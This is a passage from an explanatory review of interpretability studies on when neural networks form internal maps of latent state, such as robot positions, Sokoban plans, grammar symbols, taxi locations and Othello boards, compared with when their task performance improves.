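$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

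A lower $E$ means a better map. For example, if the model encodes four words on a line, A to D, as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared distances between neighbors add up to 3 and those between all pairs to 20, so $E$ is 0.15. If the model swaps B and C, the sum for neighbors rises to 9 while the sum for all pairs stays at 20, so $E$ rises to 0.45. A second measure correlates distances in the model's activity with distances on the grid.

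The first test was to predict a valid next word in the walk. All the models usually succeeded when the walk appeared in their own partly written reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk appeared in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. Their maps were about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Each test used the prompt length at which the model's map was best, and extending the walk to 1,500 tokens did not help.

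Lepori and colleagues then asked the models to apply a rule to the map. After the walk, the prompt gave about ten examples that paired words according to the rule, such as each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and the model had to complete a new example. The models did poorly, scoring about 40% on the 16-location grid. For one-step rules, the correct answer is always a word the model has already seen next to the given word. Picking one of those neighbors at random scores 33.3%, so 40% is barely better than guessing. On a line of 16 locations, the same strategy scores 53.3%. For the two-step rule, the walk never shows the correct pairs side by side, so 40% suggests that the models made some use of the map.

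To check whether the models had failed because they did not work out the rule from the examples, the researchers gave them the coordinates of every word. Accuracy rose substantially, to above 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the models could often work out the rule when they had the coordinates. The researchers also measured the map within the examples and found that it was weaker there than in the walk. Prompts that included worked demonstrations of the whole task did not help.

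The map may be a by-product of a simpler process, in which the model blends each word's activity with that of the words around it. Each word in a walk follows one of its neighbors on the grid, so this blending would produce a grid-like arrangement. The model could also continue the walk by repeating whatever followed the same word earlier. Unlike a two-step rule, neither process requires a mechanism that looks up locations on the grid.

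Four reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models scored near 100%. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' internal activity, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. A lenient grader accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, but some answers still failed. So the errors on the grid task could come from failing to form a map of the grid, not only from failing to use one.

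## State representations that rise together with performance

In the modular addition and colored-circle image experiments, an internal change or a hidden ability appeared thousands of steps before ordinary performance improved. In other networks, the encoding of a latent state and the ability that depends on it improve over the same period of training, and neither clearly improves first. The most thoroughly studied example is a language model that learned to write short programs.

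### Learning to write programs for a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer with 350 million weights on Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. They kept only five commands (move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up) and left out loops and conditions, so each command changes the robot's situation exactly once.

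Each of the 500,000 training examples began with five pairs of grids showing the world before and after a program had run, followed by the program, which had 6 to 10 commands. The model was trained only to predict the next token and was never given the intermediate grids. The robot's position after the third command, for example, is therefore a latent state.

Jin and Rinard tested the model by having it write a program for each of 10,000 new sets of grid pairs. A program counted as correct only if it turned all five starting grids in its set into their targets. Jin and Rinard call the share of correct programs generative accuracy. They divide training into three phases.

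| Phase | Share of training | Programs the model writes | Generative accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0–50% | Highly repetitive | About 10% | Very noisy |
| Syntax | 50–75% | Much more varied | 10% to 25% | Falls to its lowest point |
| Semantics | 75–100% | About as varied as before | 25% to 92.4% | Rises steadily |

The 10% accuracy in the babbling phase isn't evidence that the model had learned anything about the robot. About a fifth of the way through training, it answered every request with the same program, nine commands to pick up a marker. Markers under the robot don't count toward correctness, so this program has no visible effect and is correct whenever the target grids look the same as the starting grids. If the test programs' lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and every command is equally likely, that happens in about 12% of cases.

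### What the probes could read

Every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of training, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activity as it wrote programs. They also executed each partly written program to find out where the robot was. They averaged the activity over all layers, which gave 1,024 numbers per command, and trained probes on these to predict the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The probing score is the geometric mean of the accuracies on these three predictions.

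They used three types of probe: a linear one, one with a single hidden layer and one with two. At the end of training, these scored 63.2%, 79.1% and 82.3%. Over the second half of training, a straight line fitted the relationship between probe score and generative accuracy closely, with R² values of 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821 respectively. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for.)

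These high values show that the two curves rose over the same period, but they are weak evidence of which started first. The second half of training contains only nine or ten snapshots. If both curves climb steadily throughout it, a straight line fits them perfectly even if one started rising long before the other.

Jin and Rinard score the probe on single commands but the model on whole programs, the same mismatch of units as in Billa's study. If errors are independent, single-command accuracy only has to rise from about 84% to 99% for the share of working eight-command programs to rise from 25% to 92%, so part of the abruptness of the last phase could come from the metric. Consistent with this, the model's next-token predictions on the reference programs kept improving at the same rate as before while generative accuracy rose sharply.

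Probes could also predict where the robot would be one or two commands later, before the model had written those commands, but this evidence is weaker. Assuming that the robot's state would not change gave the right answer 83.9% of the time for one command ahead and 75.6% for two. Only the probe with two hidden layers beat this baseline, and only for two commands ahead (77.3%).

### Whether the probe does the computing

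A probe might succeed even if the model never tracks the robot. The model's activity could encode only the starting grid and the commands so far, and the probe could learn to execute the commands itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control can't test it, because random labels destroy the structure that a probe would need to execute a program.

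Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the commands mean. One alternative, "flip", swaps left and right turns, and the other, "adversarial", gives every command a different meaning.

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up marker | Pick up marker | Pick up marker | Turn right |
| Put down marker | Put down marker | Put down marker | Turn left |
| Turn right | Turn right | Turn left | Move |
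| Turn left | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Move | Move | Move | Turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north in open space and the program is "turn right, move". Under the original meanings, it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under flip, it ends one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

The researchers reran the model's programs under each alternative set of command meanings, then trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the same recorded activity. If the activity holds only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. If the activity encodes the robot's actual state, the new probe has to work backwards from that state and should do worse. At the end of training, the scores for the robot's current state were as follows.

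| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the alternative meanings. The original meanings' lead over the flip meanings grew with generative accuracy in the second half of training, with R² between 0.61 and 0.87. During babbling, when the raw probe scores were sometimes high, that lead was close to zero, so the control removed scores that came from the probe learning a few repetitive programs.

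The size of the lead is harder to interpret. The adversarial comparison probably overstates it, because four of the five commands now turn the robot, compared with two originally, which makes its direction harder to follow whatever the model encodes. The flip comparison is fairer, because the flipped task mirrors the original and is about as hard, but it probably understates the lead. Unless an obstacle gets in the way, a probe that can read the robot's true route can reflect it to get the flipped one. The model's true contribution likely lies between the two gaps, which for the most powerful probe are 1.7 and 6.2 points out of 82.3. The test therefore shows that the model encodes something about the robot's state, but much of the score remains open to either explanation.

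Jin and Rinard also ruled out simple recall. Because the training programs had at least six commands, the model never saw a grid produced by only one to five commands. The probe with two hidden layers still read the robot's position correctly 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five. Accuracy fell with each command, as one would expect if the model follows the program step by step and its errors accumulate.

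### Snapshots and changing programs

The timing evidence is limited because snapshots 4,000 steps apart can't show whether state representations or performance improved first if the lead was shorter than that.

The probing results are also limited because the probes read programs the model itself wrote, which changed as it learned. When every program consists of picking up markers, the robot never moves, and a probe only needs to output the starting state. The task gets harder as the programs become more varied, which is probably why the probe's score fell in the syntax phase. Changes in the programs can also raise a probe's score. The prompt includes the target grids, so once the model writes correct programs, the robot finishes where the prompt shows it. A probe that read the final position from a copy of the target would then improve along with generative accuracy, even if the model did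 not track the intermediate states.

An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids both problems. Jin and Rinard replaced the target grids with empty ones and had the model read the original reference programs, which stay the same throughout training. The probe scores were lower, ending between 54.6% and 63.8%, but they still rose with generative accuracy (R² of 0.859, 0.824 and 0.676). The joint rise therefore doesn't depend on the model's changing programs. The lead over the adversarial meanings remained at 4 to 15 points, but the lead over flip shrank to less than one point for every probe. Weaker results are unsurprising because the model had never seen an empty target in training, but no single version of the experiment combines a fixed set of programs with a clear lead over flip, the stricter control.

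If anything, the controlled scores suggest that performance improved slightly first. The probes' lead over both alternatives was around zero in the syntax phase and became clearly positive only around the final phase, after generative accuracy had risen from 10% to 25%. This is weak evidence of an order, because some of those 15 points could come from the shortest test programs, where the original and flipped meanings hardly differ and the control has little power to detect an encoding.

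### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The Karel model learned from text, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in an agent that learned by trial and reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

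The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in component for predicting the consequences of its moves. It is a recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward over time, and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. Each of its three layers has a grid of activity matching the warehouse, with 32 numbers per square.

Because the agent can see the whole board, Bush and colleagues tested whether its network represents something the board doesn't show, the agent's future moves. For each square, one concept records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept's value is one of the four directions or "never". Linear probes with only 160 weights each, given just the network's 32 activations for a square, predicted both concepts far better than probes trained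 on the raw board. Together, the predictions for all the squares often form connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues interpret as a plan.

They tested this interpretation by editing the fully trained agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Then they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

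| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits usually worked, and much more often than random ones, so the encoded plan influences what the agent does.

To find out when the plans appear, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they fitted new probes and scored them with macro F1, a measure that weights all five values equally. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a probe could score well just by answering "never" for most squares. They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how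 many more it solved than without the pause. Earlier research had used this benefit from extra thinking time as a behavioral sign of planning.

Checkpoints with better probe scores also gained more from the pause. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra time only once the plan concepts in its final layer are sufficiently well formed, and they describe the two as emerging concurrently. Their main plot compares probe scores with the gain from extra time at each checkpoint, so it shows how closely the two are related but not when either emerged. Both must have emerged in the first fifth of training, because all of these checkpoints come from that period. The agent also began to solve more levels with extra time at around the same point in training as it began to improve its plans during that time.

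These two changes should coincide, because the agent seems to use extra time to extend its plan. During the five-step pause, the finished agent's plan becomes more accurate with each round of computation. In levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. An agent should therefore begin to benefit from extra time when it becomes able to extend a plan.

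The probe scores have a weakness similar to the one in the Karel study, because the labels come from what the agent later does. If an agent moves erratically early in training, its later moves are hard for any probe to predict, whatever the agent encodes. As its play becomes more consistent, its moves become easier to predict, which could explain part of the rise in probe scores. The editing experiments cover only the finished agent, so they don't show when the plan started to affect its behavior.

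### Learning a grammar in stages

The Karel model and the Sokoban agent each give one pair of curves. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied a task with several latent variables, each useful for a different reduction in the loss. The study can therefore show whether each variable appears in the network when it is first needed to reduce the loss further.

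The task uses an invented grammar with three levels of rules. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these into two or three more, and each of those into two or three again, which gives a sentence of 8 to 27 symbols. Every level has eight possible symbols. The network receives every symbol in the sentence except the last, which it has to predict. It never receives the intermediate symbols or information about how the sentence divides into groups.

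The grouping is ambiguous. The last three symbols could form one group, or the last two could form a pair that follows some other group, and the two groupings favor different final symbols. The standard way to resolve this is the inside-outside algorithm, which works upward from the visible symbols to find which intermediate symbols could have produced them, then back down to rule out groupings that don't fit the rest of the sentence.

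Parley calculated how low the loss can go at each stage from the grammar itself. Write $v$ for the number of symbols per level and $f$ for the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. For large grammars, a network that knows that the last three symbols form a group and uses only those three has a loss of about $\ln(vf)$. A network that cannot tell whether they form a group has the higher loss

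$$\mathcal{L} \approx \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

Parley used $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$, for which the formulas give losses of 0.69 and 1.21, compared with 2.08 for random guessing. The network's loss fell in steps, with flat stretches near the calculated values.

To improve further, the network needs information about intermediate symbols. Parley took one checkpoint from each stage and trained linear probes to identify three of these intermediate symbols on 27-symbol sentences, in which every group has three members.

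| Stage | Checkpoint | What the prediction uses | Intermediate symbol needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Step 1,024 | The last three symbols, with ambiguous grouping | None |
| 1b | Step 16,384 | The last three, now recognized as a group | The one above symbols 22–24 |
| 2 | Step 262,144 | The last nine symbols | The one above symbols 19–21 |
| 3 | Step 2,097,152 | The whole sentence | The one above symbols 1–9 |

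Each intermediate symbol became readable at the stage that required it. Mathematically, no network can reach the lower loss of a later stage with only the information that was enough for an earlier one. This rules out competence without the information, at least on this task, but a network could still encode a symbol before using it. The probes can't show whether a symbol became readable at the start of a drop in the loss or somewhat earlier, because there is only one checkpoint per stage and the gaps between checkpoints are eight to sixteen times the previous step count. But Parley reports that the exact choice of checkpoint within each stage makes no qualitative difference, which counts against a long, gradual build-up while the loss is flat.

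The representation of the symbol above positions 22–24 accompanies one ability and precedes another. It becomes readable at stage 1b, when it helps the network recognize that the last three symbols form a group. The network also needs it for stage 2, where it combines the symbol with its neighbor to narrow down the final group. The representation therefore appears well before the stage 2 ability, but close measurement of the loss would show that it appears just as it first becomes useful.

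### Why the loss tends to keep the two curves together

A calculation with only two weights shows why a representation and the performance that depends on it often grow together. Suppose that a hidden state $s$ is either +1 or −1 and that the network has to output it. One weight, $u$, sets how strongly the network encodes $s$ internally, and another, $w$, sets how strongly the readout draws on that encoding. The output is $wus$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-wu)^2$. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the weights change at the rates

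$$\frac{du}{dt} = w\,(1-wu) \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = u\,(1-wu)$$

The encoding weight $u$ grows only in proportion to the readout weight $w$, so the loss doesn't improve the encoding if the output doesn't use it. The readout weight likewise grows only in proportion to $u$. The equations keep $u^2 - w^2$ constant throughout training, so the order of events depends on the starting weights.

| Encoding $u$ at start | Readout $w$ at start | Final values of $u$ and $w$ | Order |
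|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | Both strengthen together |
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 and 1.27 | Output improves as the encoding forms |
| 1 | 0 | 1.27 and 0.79 | Encoding is already present and output improves later |

The last row resembles the untrained networks in earlier sections, whose random weights already let a probe read part of the latent state. In the other rows, training has to build the encoding, and it does so only to the extent that the output benefits. Even then, the encoding and the output can cross a threshold at different times. In the first row, the encoding reaches half its final strength at time 4.1 and the output at time 4.6, because the output's strength is the product of two weights that are both still growing. A sensitive probe could detect the encoding even before time 4.1.

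The same reasoning suggests when one curve should rise before the other in a real network, although real networks have many layers and many competing ways to lower the loss. The encoding can rise first if it already serves another prediction, as in Parley's stage 1b, or if a different contribution to the output hides its effect, as memorized answers did in modular addition. Performance can rise first if a shortcut removes most of the error without the state variable, as with a model that navigates Manhattan, covered in the next section. If none of these applies and the state variable is useful only for the measured task, the two should rise together, as they did in Karel and Sokoban.

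### When decodability falls with further training

The loss rewards a representation only while later parts of the network need it, so a representation can also become harder to read. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found this in a transformer that learned to imitate agents in a grid world. Each agent visited colored cells in a set order, avoiding walls and other colors. The transformer learned to predict the agents' next moves and observations from earlier ones, without seeing their goals.

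This world has four subgoals, each of which consists of visiting two particular colored cells one after the other. Linear probes trained to identify the agent's current subgoal scored about 30% in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the six-layer network onward. If the four subgoals are equally common, chance is 25%. The probes can't score high at every moment, because an agent that has taken only a few steps could be heading for several places. They did become more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent's route unfolded.

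Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the probing on versions of the network trained for different numbers of steps and averaged over ten runs. Close to the output, probe accuracy got worse once training went beyond 100,000 steps, but by another measure the network's encoding of subgoals kept improving. For each subgoal, the researchers trained a small linear edit to the network's activity that would steer it toward that subgoal. They then applied these edits in an order the network had never seen, on a task with twelve colored cells, twice as many as in any training task. The edits generally worked better on networks that had trained longer, whether those had four, six or eight layers.

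The two results are compatible because they come from different depths of the network. The edits worked best near the middle, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that later layers translate a subgoal into individual moves. If so, the last layer needs only the next move, and further training could remove the rest of the subgoal information there while the middle layers keep it. The researchers don't test this explanation directly.

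A developer who probed only the last layer would see the representation weaken after 100,000 steps and might conclude that the network was losing information about the agents' goals, when it was in fact becoming easier to steer toward them. The decline is visible only when layers are probed separately. Jin and Rinard averaged the Karel model's activity over all its layers, so a similar change in a few layers would be hard to see in their curves.

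## Good performance before a precise internal map

A network can also become competent while its internal map is still rough. The best-studied possible examples are networks trained to give taxi directions in Manhattan, although two research groups disagree about how good the map inside one of them is.

### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, described Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example was a route, written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights only to predict the next item in these sequences. The data never include the street map or the taxi's position partway along a route, so both are latent.

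The researchers trained one network on each of three kinds of route: the shortest route, the shortest route after random changes to the street lengths, and a random walk. All three networks did well by the usual measures. Their top predicted turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of the routes they wrote between new pairs of points were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

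Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a model's next turn is legal is a weak test of whether it has a map. They illustrate this with an invented game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until every column is full. A player who picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Only a test that looks many moves ahead can distinguish this player from one who tracks the board.

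They therefore added three tests. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, since any directions that can follow one route can follow the other. The distinction test checks whether, for two routes that lead to different situations, the network accepts the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The detour test replaces some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and counts how many routes remain valid.

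| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks did best, but it still failed the compression test half the time. Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt a street map from 6,400 of its routes, using a procedure that added a false street only when no true one would fit. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. For comparison, they rebuilt the map from valid routes with turns mislabeled at random, at the network's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not random. They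 concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

### A second look inside the same network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. To locate the taxi, they checked which direction the current activity matched best. At layer 18 of 48, this identified 99.6% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time. Linear probes could also decode where the streets lead. For intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves.

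A causal intervention showed that the network uses the encoded position. The researchers placed the taxi at an intersection $X$, one turn from its destination, and edited the activity $h$ to encode a different intersection $T$. The destination was also one turn from $T$, but in another direction:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the directions for the two intersections. Without the edit, the network never chose the turn that would be correct from $T$. With the edit, it chose that turn in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

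The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they deleted it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Deleting a random signal of the same size left the figure at 94%. Making legal moves and reaching the destination therefore depend on different information.

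Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between the intersections' directions. The network represents 4,516 of them in a small part of its activity, so the angle between a direction and its nearest neighbor averages only 48°. When the signal for the true position is weak and the noise is strong, the direction for another intersection can become the most active. The network then favors turns that are legal there, which may be illegal where the taxi is.

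The network departs from the street map mostly on long trips that training rarely covered. The test trips used to rebuild the map began a median of 32 turns from the destination, compared with 9 in training. In 57.4% of the departures, the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go, though such moments made up only 5.4% of the test trips and 0.1% of ordinary trips.

As a repair, the researchers added the direction for the true intersection after every turn. This raised the share of test trips that stayed on the streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on a harsher detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. They had to supply the true position, so the experiment shows that the rest of the network responds properly to a clear position signal. More than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so there may be other causes.

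They also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network encoded the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 turns away to 61–99, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore mostly reflects how difficult the rest of the trip is. The result also depends on a cutoff, because the test accepts a continuation only if each turn has a probability above 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that needs no such cutoff.

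The two studies agree that the network drives unreliably on unfamiliar trips. The second study shows that a missing map isn't the reason for the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues' method reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and position edits usually worked for 14.9% and 16.9%. Both networks still had a goal compass that could steer them.

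Even the shortest-route network has some internal map. In a separate experiment, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged directions. But edits made with the probe's directions worked 20.5% of the time, while edits made with the averaged directions worked 35.5% of the time. The position can be decoded, but it influences the output much less than in the random-walk network. This is the clearest case of a finished network that is very good at its trained task but has only a rough map that it can use.

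### One training run, checkpoint by checkpoint

To find out when each signal appears, Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on random walks for 300,000 steps and measured it at twelve checkpoints. The network has the same 48 layers, but each uses 384 numbers per position instead of 1,600. The table shows results from seven of the checkpoints.

| Step | Legal-move sets correct | Goal-direction error | Intersections identified at least 50% of the time | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Trips that stay on the streets | Detour success |
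|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 78° | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 33° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 25° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20° | 96.6% | 40.4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 100% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18° | 100% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

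The legal-move column gives the percentage of intersections whose direction contains exactly the right set of turns. To measure this, the researchers passed the average activity for each intersection through the network's output layer and counted a turn as legal if it received more than 3% probability. Always guessing the most common set would score 9.6%. By step 1,500, the sets were right for 87% of intersections and the goal-direction error had fallen to 25°, where 90° is random, but the activity reliably identified only 9% of intersections.

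The network's representation of precise location developed later, mostly between steps 1,500 and 45,000, while detour success rose from 4% to 60%. Edits to the represented position took even longer to become dependable. They usually worked for 33% of intersections at step 1,500 (10% without any edit) and for 88% at the end of training. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the signals for legal moves and goal direction mature before the signal for precise location.

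Part of that order could come from how they measured the signals. They read the legal-move sets from activity averaged over many visits, which cancels noise, but scored location on single moments. The strictness of the location test also matters, since almost all intersections passed the 50% test by step 5,000 but the 90% test only by about step 45,000. The result also comes from a single run, and onsets can shift by thousands of steps between runs, as Billa's repetitions showed.

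The internal signals came first. At step 1,500, the legal-move sets were mostly right, but only 3.3% of trips stayed on the streets. The network may still have been fairly good at single turns, since a network that chose a legal turn 95% of the time would complete only about 5% of 60-turn trips without an error. The checkpoint measurements don't include the legality of single turns, so they can't confirm this.

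### Right turns without exact locations

A network could choose legal turns before it can tell intersections apart, because many intersections allow the same moves. The 4,516 intersections fall into 104 groups with identical legal moves, an average of about 43 per group, and a network needs to know only the group to predict a legal next turn. For example, if intersections A and B both allow only north and east, a network that encodes their group but can't distinguish A from B still predicts legal turns at both.

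Confusing A with B doesn't raise the loss until one turn later. Suppose the next intersection north of A allows north and west, while the one north of B allows only east. After a turn north, a network that confused A with B can't tell which turns are legal. Knowing the exact location therefore lowers the loss on later predictions. Similarly, Parley's network encoded each grammar symbol at the stage that needed it. Early on, the network can probably guess some groups from the last few turns alone, since a street the taxi has followed north for several blocks often continues north.

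The checkpoints fit this account. Beckmann and colleagues measured the share of intersections whose direction was closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This share was already 32% at step 50, partly because each average includes the intersection being tested. It rose to 87% at step 1,500 and 98% at step 10,000, then fell to 89% by the end. The average angle between neighboring directions widened from 25° at step 1,500 to 46°, so the network was separating intersections that it had first lumped together.

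The remaining grouping is useful. When the wrong intersection briefly became most active in the large network but the trip still succeeded, it and the correct intersection typically had the same legal moves. In one type of failure, the two typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

A smaller network behaved better than the large one without having a more complete map. A finished 384-wide network, trained by another group, kept 96.7% of test trips on the streets, compared with 91.5% for the 1,600-wide one, and succeeded on 77.5% of detour trips, compared with 63.1%. Both networks reliably identified more than 99% of intersections, and position edits worked for 88.5% of intersections in the small network and 94.0% in the large one. The small network's map was more reliable, with the wrong intersection most active on 0.56% of turns, compared with 1.52% in the large one. But the small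 network also trained six times as long, on 28.4 billion tokens instead of 4.7 billion, so the comparison doesn't show that size made the difference.

### Small networks and separate rules in Othello

A small Othello network also performed well with only an approximate internal map of the board. The one-layer, one-head network of Hazineh and colleagues made legal predictions 94.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% to 99.9% for their larger networks. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers. In the eight-layer network they were 90.8% accurate, which is about six wrong squares out of 64. Editing the one-layer network's map also failed to change its moves to match.

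The difference between a 94.9% and a 99.9% legality rate is large over a full game. If errors were independent, the smallest network, at 94.9%, would get through all 59 predictions without an illegal one in about 5% of games, and the best network, at 99.9%, would do so in about 94%. Coarse rules are enough to reach the lower rate but not the higher one.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the standard eight-layer Othello-GPT that follows one of these rules. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong.

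*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched systematically for neurons that follow simple rules. It fitted each neuron with a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. In the layer the paper calls layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted those neurons.

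The rules don't fully explain how the model predicts legal moves. For each of 48 squares away from the center, the researchers deleted the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern but usually partial, so other mechanisms must also support the move. The paper cites later work on one of them, a set of circuits that track flipped discs and don't follow simple rules.

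Researchers have interpreted this evidence in opposite ways. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* contrasts the argument that the encoded board causally drives Othello-GPT's moves with the finding by Lin and colleagues that its world model is fragmented. These two claims are compatible. The decision trees take the board state as input and describe how neurons compute with it. A network can assemble an accurate board from many local rules, and Othello-GPT's board is over 99% accurate in its later layers. The rules therefore show that the computation is piecemeal, but not that the map is rough. Nobody has tracked these neurons through training, so it isn't known whether the rules formed before the board did.

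### Whether the map carries over to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested another behavior, how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labeled move sequences, and recorded the labels it assigned to new sequences. They repeated the procedure with 100 different labelings. If the network learns in terms of boards, two sequences that reach the same board should get the same label, and sequences that reach different boards should often get different ones.

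Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the network gives to sequence $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the board that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. Their transformer ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time but scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not made the network generalize based on the board position.

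The network was more likely to treat two different boards as one if they allowed the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. It was then fine-tuned to predict the force on a planet, and a search for a formula that fitted its answers produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples, none of them Newton's.

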